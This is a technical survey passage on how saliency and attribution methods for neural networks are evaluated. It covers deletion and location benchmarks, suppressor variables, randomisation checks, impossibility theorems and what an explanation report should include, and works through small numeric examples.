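Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned deletion into a general procedure for comparing heatmaps. On three collections of photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe one such experiment with the GoogleNet classifier and 5,040 ImageNet photographs. They ranked patches of 9 by 9 pixels by either the size of the gradient or the propagated relevance, then replaced them one by one with random values. The score fell much faster with the relevance ranking. In a second experiment, they set the highest-ranked words in 4,154 newsgroup posts to zero, and the classifier's accuracy again fell more with the relevance ranking.

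Replacing pixels with random values also compares the input with a reference. In a linear model, replacing a pixel with a random value between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as setting it to 0.5, which is grey. This differs from adding noise to the pixel's own value, the case in which Picard and colleagues found the plain gradient optimal. Both experiments therefore used a reference, either grey or zero, which the gradient does not. The size of the gradient also has no sign, so it can't separate a patch that supports the class from one that counts against it. Propagation was better at choosing what to remove in these experiments, but several differences between the methods could explain this.

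Samek and colleagues illustrate the gradient's different purpose with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The gradient highlights the flowers. Changing those pixels could reveal more of the bird and raise the score, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. A deletion test measures whether the highlighted pixels are such evidence, so highlighting the flowers counts as a mistake.

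### Sums with known contributions

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) includes a test on sentences that separates the effect of the sign from other effects. The paper studied LSTMs, networks that read a sequence step by step and store information in a memory. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. The propagation rule that did best in the paper's tests assigns all the relevance of such a product to the signal and none to the gate.

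Their network sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and put the change in accuracy on a scale where 0 means random removal and 100 means removal in the order given by occlusion. Occlusion deletes each word and records the change in the class's probability. This is almost the same procedure as the test, so occlusion is a natural choice for the upper mark.

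| Explanation | Removing the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences | Removing the least relevant words from misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |

The right-hand column shows whether an explanation can identify words that are evidence against the true class, since removing them should correct the classification. Squared gradients are never negative, so the lowest ones belong to words that hardly matter, such as "the", and removing those words corrected fewer classifications than removing words at random. In the left-hand column, where the sign matters less, the squared gradient beats random removal but is still well behind.

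Arras and colleagues also devised a task in which the correct contributions seem certain. Each step of a sequence contains two numbers, one of which is zero. At two of the steps, the nonzero number is in the first position. In one version of the task, the network has to add these two nonzero numbers, and in the other it has to subtract the later one from the earlier one. It should ignore everything else. They trained 50 LSTMs for each version, each with a single memory cell, and tested them on 2,500 sequences. An explanation passes if its relevances follow the two numbers (with a minus sign for the one subtracted) and are close to zero elsewhere.

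| Explanation | Addition: correlation with the two numbers | Addition: share on the two steps | Subtraction: correlation with the two numbers | Subtraction: share on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.000 and 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.979 and −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Propagation, all to the signal | 1.000 and 1.000 | 99.9% | 0.985 and −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Propagation, half to the gate | 0.290 and 0.515 | 54.1% | 0.077 and −0.289 | 42.3% |
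| Occlusion | 1.000 and 1.000 | 99.8% | 0.990 and −0.690 | 25.4% |

Arras and colleagues left the plain gradient out of the table, saying that it performed poorly. It could hardly have passed, because the task tests for each number's contribution to the sum, and the derivatives don't depend on the numbers. For the sum of 0.9 and −0.6, both derivatives are correctly 1, as they would be for any other pair.

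Even in the subtraction task, the correct contributions depend on the reference. The numbers in this task all lie between 0.5 and 1. For 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, a comparison with zero gives contributions of 0.9 and −0.6. A comparison with the average value of 0.75 gives 0.15 and 0.15, because the first number is above average and the number subtracted is below it. Both pairs add up to 0.3. Over many sequences, the contributions from either reference correlate perfectly with the numbers, so both would pass the test.

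Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed on subtraction because the network had always seen two relevant numbers during training and could not properly handle a sequence with one missing. If so, its output on the damaged sequence is weak evidence of how it used the intact one. A deletion test on the same network would have the same problem and might give a correct ranking a low score.

Passing the arithmetic tasks is a modest achievement, because the correct output is linear in the two relevant numbers. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that the best propagation rule performed worse when the network had more memory cells.

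### Questions about rendered scenes

Location tests on photographs are unreliable because a classifier may use an object's surroundings. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and label an empty green landscape as a herd of sheep. Relevance on the grass would correctly explain the sheep prediction, but a location test would count it as an error. Pointing to the centre of a photograph also scores well on these tests.

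One benchmark uses computer-generated scenes in which 3 to 10 simple objects stand on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The explanation should highlight that sphere and ignore the other objects. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones, all about the same 10,000 scenes. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly.

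The main measure is the share of total relevance that falls on the object the question is about. Another measure takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the object has and counts how many lie on it. The table gives averages for correctly answered simple questions. Its last column counts relevance on any object in the scene.

| Explanation | Relevance on the object | Relevance on the object, large objects only | Top-ranked pixels on the object | Relevance on any object |
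|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients, grey reference | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Much of the gradient's disadvantage comes from small objects. For large ones, it puts 82% of its relevance in the right place, slightly more than Integrated Gradients. When Integrated Gradients misses the target object, nearly all its relevance lands on another object, whereas a third of the gradient's relevance falls on the background.

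Arras and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its best result on the benchmark itself, so the figures are upper limits. Integrated Gradients drops from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black reference, because the grey background then differs from the reference and can receive relevance. SmoothGrad would lose at least 0.10 with the noise level and number of samples its developers recommend. Gradient × input might improve if the network took pixel values centred on zero, since the background would then be close to zero.

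How the colour channels are combined also matters. For the share of relevance, a sum of squares usually worked best, but squaring exaggerates large values, so these shares don't show how a method divides the score.

To check whether the network relies on the object, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The results barely changed, with the share for propagation rising from 0.85 to 0.87 and the share for the gradient staying at 0.49.

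### The right object for the wrong answer

The propagation method that did best on CLEVR-XAI uses the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf had found that maps made with this rule nearly ignore the network's upper layers. Arras and colleagues responded that they saw no harm from this in a 12-layer network and suggested that it may matter only in much deeper ones.

Sixt and Landgraf then trained a similar network, which reached 93.5% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps. When they explained a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", the maps looked the same, but when they changed the question, the maps highlighted other objects.

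They attribute this to the network's design, which combines a numerical summary of the question with the image features from each pair of locations and learns the two together. Image features that match the question therefore produce larger activations, and the z⁺ rule passes relevance to large activations. The map highlights the cyan sphere because the question mentions it. If someone retrained the final layers to answer "cube" for every sphere, the map would stay the same.

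The benchmark can't detect this fault, because the correct region for a question is the same whatever the answer. A high score shows that an explanation finds the object the question is about, but not that it reflects why the network answered "metal" rather than "rubber". Arras and colleagues also tried the ε rule in the last three layers, which lets the answer influence the map more, and the results were equal or only slightly worse. On this evidence, someone who needs a map for a particular answer loses little by mixing the rules.

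### Deletion scores and masks in 2026

In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) ran deletion and location tests on the same maps. The paper proposes explanations based on the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix that summarises a model's gradients over its training set. It compares these explanations with several existing methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients with a black reference.

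Three of the tasks use 8-by-8-pixel grey images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The shape is added to a noisy background, multiplied with it, or added at a random position and angle. The fourth task uses CLEVR-XAI scenes, but the network only has to classify them by whether most objects are metal or rubber. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted pixels and the correct region, divided by the area they cover together. Better explanations have higher overlap and lower deletion scores.

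| Task | Overlap: random map | Overlap: gradient | Overlap: Integrated Gradients | Deletion: random map | Deletion: gradient | Deletion: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape added | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.560 | 0.466 | 0.463 |
| Shape multiplied | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.547 | 0.462 | 0.460 |
| Shape moved and rotated | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Metal or rubber | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

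For moved and rotated shapes, Integrated Gradients overlaps with the correct pixels more than twice as much as the gradient does, but their deletion scores are identical. For multiplied shapes, Integrated Gradients has a better deletion score than the gradient, although it overlaps with the correct pixels less than a random map does. In the rendered scenes, neither method's deletion score is distinguishable from chance. Judged only by deletion scores, the two methods would have seemed practically equal on all four tasks.

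In a fifth task, the class depends on whether certain pixels differ from one another. Katakam reports negative overlaps for this task, down to −0.142 for Integrated Gradients. Overlap is a ratio of areas and can't be negative, so these figures must measure something else and aren't comparable with the rest.

Integrated Gradients had poor overlap in the rendered scenes, but it placed 97% of relevance on objects in the original benchmark. The network, the question and the measure all differed between the two tests, but the black reference is also a likely cause, given how much it worsened the earlier results. Katakam leaves the effect of the reference to future work.

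The AGOP results show a weakness of tests in which the correct region is fixed. For multiplied shapes, the AGOP map has the highest overlap, 0.337. It averages squared gradients over the training set, so it is the same for every image and can't explain a single prediction. It does well because the shape is always in the same place, and its overlap falls to 0.080 when the shape moves.

### A feature that only cancels noise

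Tests with known regions also assume that a feature unrelated to the label should receive no relevance. A suppressor variable is unrelated to the label but helps the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose an electrode on the scalp records x1 = s + n, where s is a brain signal of 1 or −1 that determines the label, and n is noise from a muscle. A second electrode, on the cheek, records only the noise, so x2 = n. The score x1 − x2 equals s, so its sign always gives the correct label, even though x2 alone contains no information about the label.

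If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the input is (4, 3) and the score is 1. The explanations give the following values.

| Explanation | x1 | x2, the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | −3 |
| Taylor decomposition from the nearest root, (3.5, 3.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Taylor decomposition from (3, 3) | 1 | 0 |

The gradient always gives the suppressor as much weight as the informative electrode. The decomposition depends on the root point. At the root (3, 3), the noise is the same as in the input and only the signal is missing, so the suppressor gets no relevance. But finding this root requires knowing which part of the recording is noise, and a method that uses only the model and one input doesn't have that information.

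In 2014, Haufe and colleagues warned brain researchers against reading the weights of a linear model as a map of where a signal originates (*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*). They proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which records how the features vary together in the data. If the noise has a variance of 9, this gives 10 − 9 = 1 for x1 and 9 − 9 = 0 for x2. The result describes how each feature relates to the signal, so computing it requires data as well as the model.

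In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2023) turned the warning into a requirement that a feature count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They analysed a two-feature problem of this kind and showed that most of the popular methods they examined violate the requirement when the noise in the two features is correlated.

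The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the model, and this model does use x2. Setting x2 to zero changes the score from 1 to 4. An engineer who read "no relevance" and unplugged the second electrode would make the predictions much less accurate. Without that electrode, the best prediction uses the sign of x1, which is correct only about 63% of the time if the noise is normally distributed.

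Both sides accept the arithmetic. A relevance of −3 for the cheek electrode correctly describes what the model computes from a zero reference, but a neurologist would be wrong to conclude from it that the cheek contains a brain signal. The requirement is therefore reasonable for studies that use a model to learn about the world, but too strict for checking the model itself. Benchmarks that mark only the class-related pixels as correct impose the requirement even if their users don't intend it, because they penalise relevance on any pixel that the network uses to cancel noise.

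### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test that needs neither replacement values nor correct regions. The test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed.

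CLEVR-XAI gives nearly the opposite ranking. Guided Backpropagation placed 58% of its relevance on the correct object, more than the gradient, and Grad-CAM came last. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation test is too far from the actual prediction to compare the methods finely. They make a similar objection to a retraining test in which the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings.

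The objection to retraining is that it can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose two features are always equal and the original model uses only the first. A perfect explanation ranks this feature first, and the researchers remove it from the training data and retrain the model. The new model uses the second feature instead and loses no accuracy, so the explanation appears no better than chance.

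Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, gave two reasons not to rank explanation methods by the randomisation test. First, uninformative maps can score very well, since a map of pure noise that changes every time looks completely different after randomisation. Second, a correct explanation may rightly stay similar, because randomising the upper layers doesn't alter the activations below them.

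For example, suppose two units in a lower layer output 10 and 1, and the layer above adds them up with random weights drawn from the same normal distribution. The unit that outputs 10 contributes more about 94% of the time, so an explanation that measures contributions should usually rank it first both before and after randomisation. The gradient with respect to these units is the two random weights, so it ranks each unit first half the time. The test therefore favours the gradient over methods that multiply by activations, much as a deletion test favours methods with a similar reference.

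This weakens the randomisation test as a way of ranking methods, but it doesn't address Sixt and Landgraf's result. They left the trained network unchanged and computed explanations for two different answers. The contributions to "sphere" and "cube" come from different weights, which training adjusted to distinguish the two, and an explanation of either answer should reflect those weights.

### Results that agree across tests

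Relevance propagation did better than the plain gradient in deletion tests on photographs, newsgroup posts and film reviews, and in locating objects in rendered scenes. It also found verbs' subjects more often in GPT-2 and Llama, though the AttnLRP variant only tied with the gradient on BERT base. Its advantage over the gradient is the most consistent result, but the tests are not fully independent. Samek and Müller, who worked on the deletion tests, helped to develop relevance propagation, and Samek also co-authored CLEVR-XAI, the test with rendered scenes.

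The evidence on gradient × input is mixed. It beat the plain gradient by 66 to 35 on film reviews and did slightly better on Llama, but it did slightly worse on CLEVR-XAI and much worse on BERT. This may be partly because zero means black for a pixel but the network's own zero for a word embedding.

The choice of reference alone can determine whether Integrated Gradients beats the gradient. On CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients places 71% of its relevance on the correct object with a grey reference and 27% with a black one, compared with 49% for the gradient. A benchmark that uses only one reference can rank either method first.

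The rankings from these methods also differ widely. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

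## Choosing which explanation to report

Two explanations of the same prediction can rank the features in opposite orders and both be right when they answer different questions. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of two investments, whose total value after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Suppose someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second, but its total of 115,000 requires 10,000.) Because the model is linear, noise, saturation and approximation error can't explain the reversal.

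### Matching the question to the procedure

The running example, f = x1² + 2·x2 − 1 at the input (3, 1), gives the following answers.

| Question | Procedure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does a small change in each feature affect the score? | Gradient at the input | 6 per unit of x1, 2 per unit of x2 |
| How far can small changes to all features together move the score? | Sum of the absolute derivatives, times the largest allowed change | About 0.8 if each feature may change by 0.1 |
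| Why does this input score higher than (1, 0)? | Complete decomposition with (1, 0) as the reference point | 8 from x1, 2 from x2 |
| What is the smallest change that brings the score to zero? | Direct search | Move to (1.29, −0.33), a distance of 2.17 |

The robustness estimate of 0.8 is accurate for small steps, since lowering both features by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.79. It is less reliable over longer distances. Dividing the score by the length of the gradient (10/6.32) gives an estimated distance of 1.58 to the nearest root, but the actual distance is 2.17. If the score became steeper on the way down, the estimate could instead overstate that distance, which is the more dangerous error. A claim about robustness to larger changes therefore needs tests with changes of that size.

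Suppose a decision depends on whether the score is positive. The gradient, gradient × input and the complete decomposition all rank x1 first. But changing x1 alone can never reverse the decision, because with x2 = 1 the score is x1² + 1, which is always at least 1. Lowering x2 by slightly more than 5 does reverse it. A direct search for the smallest change that reverses the decision can find this, and it can be limited to changes that are possible in practice, which rules out making a loan applicant younger. The search may miss the smallest change, but anyone can check a proposed change by running the model on the changed input.

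The gradient couldn't have revealed this, because the linear score 6·x1 + 2·x2 − 10 also equals 10 at (3, 1) and has the same gradient there, but reaches zero when x1 is lowered to 1.33. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes more generally that a single local explanation gives no information about a model's decision function unless we also know that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

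### Why one map can't show both slopes and totals

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, in general, no map can show both slopes and totals for piecewise-linear models, which include ReLU networks. Such a map would make the choice unnecessary. It would have to satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence means that the map is the same for every input in a linear region and depends only on that region's weights and bias. Completeness, which they define more broadly than the usual sum, requires only that one can calculate f(x) from the map and the input, or f(x) − f(x̃) from the two points and their maps.

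For example, the models min(1, x1 + x2) and min(1.5, x1 + x2) both have the gradient (1, 1) at the reference point, the origin, and (0, 0) at the input (1, 1). But between those points the score rises by 1 in the first model and by 1.5 in the second, so these two gradients don't determine the rise.

Weak dependence would also allow a map that uses the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret rule this out with a counting argument. With two features, a linear region has three parameters (two weights and a bias), but a map has only two numbers, so some different sets of parameters must produce the same map. This holds only if the map varies continuously with the parameters, a condition the proof doesn't mention. Without it, a map could encode the bias in the distant decimal places of a weight, though nobody could read the result as an explanation.

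An explanation can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence in linear models, in ReLU networks without biases, and when the input and baseline lie in the same linear region. Otherwise it can satisfy only one. The gradient satisfies weak dependence, while Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness. For the score 3·max(0, x1 − 1) + 2·x2, the gradient is (3, 2) at both (2, 2) and (4, 4). Integrated Gradients from the origin gives (3, 4) at (2, 2) but (9, 8) at (4, 4), so the ranking of the two features reverses within one linear region.

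Srinivas and Fleuret call a similar reversal counter-intuitive, because the score's sensitivity hasn't changed. The relevances are still correct as amounts, however, and the reversal misleads only someone who reads them as slopes. Raising both features from 0 to 2 adds 3 through x1 and 4 through x2.

### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to report the gradient together with the bias terms that gradient × input leaves out, which they call the full-gradient representation. For the small network 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − 2) at (5, 3), it consists of the gradient (2, −1) and the bias term −2. These numbers stay the same throughout the linear region, and together with the input they recover the score of 5. However, the explanation is no longer a map with one number per feature.

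FullGrad turns this representation into a picture for convolutional networks. These networks apply each filter at every position in an image, so a filter's bias terms form a small image of their own. FullGrad takes the absolute values of gradient × input and of all these bias images, rescales each image to between 0 and 1, enlarges it to full size and adds everything up. Taking absolute values alone would turn 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 into 15, so the picture isn't complete. Srinivas and Fleuret say that FullGrad is only an approximation and that their impossibility result applies to it too.

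Blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked least relevant in ImageNet photographs changed the network's output less than blacking out those chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. A version of FullGrad that kept the signs worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, but worse in the pixel tests. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the processing, such as whether to keep the signs, to suit the measure that matters for the application.

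Even the exact representation may not help a user who wants to know which feature produced the score. If a network computes min(1, x1 + x2) as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), the full-gradient representation at (1, 1) adds up to the correct score but assigns all of it to the constant 1 and none to either feature.

### What complete relevances leave undecided

Some questions remain open even when the relevances add up exactly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who must decide, from the relevances alone, which of two behaviours the score shows, such as rising or falling, when one feature varies within a fixed distance of its current value.

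Their theorem covers methods that are complete and that, in an additive model, give each feature the relevance it would have if its own term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values qualify. The theorem also assumes that the reference differs from the input by more than the fixed distance in the feature being explained. If there are many reference points, only some of them have to differ this much. The possible models must include every continuous function that shows either behaviour near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Large ReLU networks can represent such functions.

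Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the relevances is guaranteed to do better than guessing. A rule that correctly identifies every rising model at least 90% of the time will correctly identify some falling models at most 10% of the time. Ignoring the relevances and answering "rising" at random 90% of the time gives the same guarantee.

Three scores with a single feature show the reason. The input is x = 2 and the reference point is 0.

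| Score | Relevance of x | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(1, x) | 1 | 0 |
| 2·x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

Each score rises by 1 between the two points, so completeness requires the relevance to be 1 in each case. Yet increasing x further would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model. Zero relevance also does not mean that small changes in x have no effect. The score |x − 1| is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so x gets no relevance, but the slope of the score at x = 2 is 1.

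The theorem isn't about disagreement between methods, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a kind of faithfulness, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. In the table, all complete methods agree on a relevance of 1, and none of them gives the slope. That relevance is still a correct measure of how much higher the score is at 2 than at 0.

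The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and a typical case may be better. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models with the score a·x² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the relevance and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of these models. If the reference is always 0.8, the figure is only about 2%. Under their proposition, it should exceed 25% in both cases, so the proposition needs an extra condition, such as a mean reference of zero. The example also shows that the relevance is a better guide to small changes when the reference is close to the input.

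The gradient distinguishes all three scores in the table, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues add a guarantee that the gradient can be used to distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones for small enough changes in the input. As printed, the guarantee uses one step size for a whole class of models. But the score K·(x − 2)² has a gradient of zero at x = 2 for every K, while the change in score over any fixed step grows without limit as K increases. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on curvature or a step size chosen for each model.

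Their experiments are consistent with this more cautious reading. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether explanations showed which way to change a feature and whether the score was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on individual pixels.

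Running the model on changed inputs answers such questions directly. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1 and the user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 changes the score by 0.01. If it does, the score differs from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so eleven runs at random points in the range will detect the change more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

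### Neighbourhoods and measured disagreement

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the score, but differ in where the model has to fit and how they measure its error. The gradient fits the model in an extremely small area around the input, and SmoothGrad fits it over a cloud of noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients fits it along the whole line from the origin to the input, while gradient × input fits it only along the short stretch nearest the input. Taylor decomposition isn't among the eight, but by the same logic its derivatives give a linear model that fits a small area around the reference point.

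Under the "no free lunch" theorem for explanations, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit another badly, unless the model is simple enough for the explanation to match it everywhere. For x² between 0 and 3, the tangent at 3 is nearly exact near that point but is off by 9 at x = 0. The best straight line for the whole range, meaning the one with the smallest maximum error, is still off by 1.125 in places. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the best line. Its practical value is the advice to choose the neighbourhood before the method.

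To choose among methods, Han and colleagues also propose testing whether an explanation of a linear model returns the model's weights. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass, but Integrated Gradients and gradient × input return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or versions of the other methods without the multiplication. This test favours one of the investor's two questions, because 1.05 and 10 pass while 105,000 and 10,000 fail, although the latter correctly describe where the money came from.

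Han and colleagues found the same division in their experiments with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations to each other, and so did Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and occlusion. When they replaced the least important features with zero, occlusion and the methods that multiply by the input did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

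How much two explanations disagree also depends on the measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares methods by several measures, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives their formulas. Suppose the top three features are income, age and debt in one explanation, and age, income and savings in another, in those orders. The explanations share two of their top three features, so feature agreement is 67%. None of these features has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is zero. The length of the lists matters too, because feature agreement always reaches 100% once they include every feature.

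Sarpong and Commey suggest checks to make before concluding that two methods really disagree. The methods should explain the same score in terms of the same features, use the same reference and treat missing features alike. The approximation error of each method should also be known. When the gradient and a decomposition rank features differently, the comparison fails these checks because the gradient has no reference.

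Retraining can also change an explanation. If two features are interchangeable, a new network may rely on a different one than the old network did and be just as accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses the existence of such equally good models to derive a formal limit on rankings of correlated features. An explanation of one trained network therefore can't establish which of the two features matters in the world.

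### What to report

Six items let a reader check a Taylor decomposition. For the running example, they take little space.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | x1² + 2·x2 − 1, which is 10 at the input (3, 1) |
| Where the derivative was taken | At the reference point |
| Reference point | (1, 0), where the score is 0 |
| Sum of relevances and f(x) − f(x̃) | 4 + 2 = 6, compared with 10 |
| Remainder | 4 |
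| Result with a second reference | From (0, 0.5): relevances of 0 and 1, so the ranking reverses |

The remainder shows that the relevances miss 40% of the difference, and the second reference shows that the ranking can change with the reference point. Each reference point requires one extra run of the model and one backward pass, plus any search needed to find it. A report of Integrated Gradients can include the same items, but with the path instead of the single point where the derivative is taken. A report of the plain gradient needs no reference or sum, but it should give the units of the features and a test with a change of realistic size, such as moving x1 from 3 to 4.

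Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items and covers many more methods:

1. the model and its score
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the map for display
3. the reference
4. how the method represents missing features
5. the path or sampling procedure
6. the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
7. the approximation error
8. a randomisation test
9. measures of faithfulness and stability
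10. known weaknesses in the setting

Both lists include the score and the reference, and the point where the derivative is taken falls under the path. But the checklist doesn't explicitly require reporting the sum of the relevances alongside f(x) − f(x̃), or using a second reference. Listing completeness as a property of the method is a weaker safeguard than measuring the sum, because whether gradient × input is complete depends on the network's biases.

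One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports describes Integrated Gradients with a blurred reference and 200 steps, and gives an integration error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. That figure wouldn't reveal whether the program computed attributions for the wrong logit, because both runs would contain the same mistake and agree. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual difference in score between the input and the reference would reveal the mistake.

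The checklist is stronger on what counts as a feature and how the map was made than on how the map was processed afterwards. Its six items don't cover taking absolute values or rescaling, which can change how readers interpret the map. A study should also report these steps and, for sampled methods, the approximation error. The randomisation and faithfulness tests are more useful for comparing methods across many inputs than for checking one explanation.

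### "Feature 1 accounts for 75% of the score"

Suppose a report on the running example claims that x1 accounts for 75% of the score, because the gradient is (6, 2) and 6/(6 + 2) is 75%. But the derivatives are slopes, and they sum to 8, while the score is 10. Changing the constant in the formula would change the score but leave x1's share at 75%. The share also depends on the units, so recording x1 in millimetres instead of centimetres would lower it to 23% even though the score would stay the same.

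The claim also lacks a reference point. The complete methods from the earlier sections all agree on this example once the reference point is fixed, but the share they attribute to x1 varies widely with the reference point.

| Reference point | Difference in score | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| (0, 0.5) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
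| (3, −4) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| (1.22, −0.25) | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 8 | −2 | 133% |

The root at about (1.22, −0.25) happens to give 75%, but the gradient gives no reason to choose it. Percentages can stop making sense when one relevance is negative, as with the reference (1, 2), so amounts are safer to report.

Correctly interpreted, the 75% means that if both features increase by the same small amount, x1 produces about three quarters of the resulting rise in the score. For example, adding 0.01 to each raises the score by about 0.08, of which 0.06 comes from x1. An author who wants to explain the score of 10 should instead write: "Compared with (1, 0), where the score is 0, feature 1 contributes 8 points and feature 2 contributes 2."
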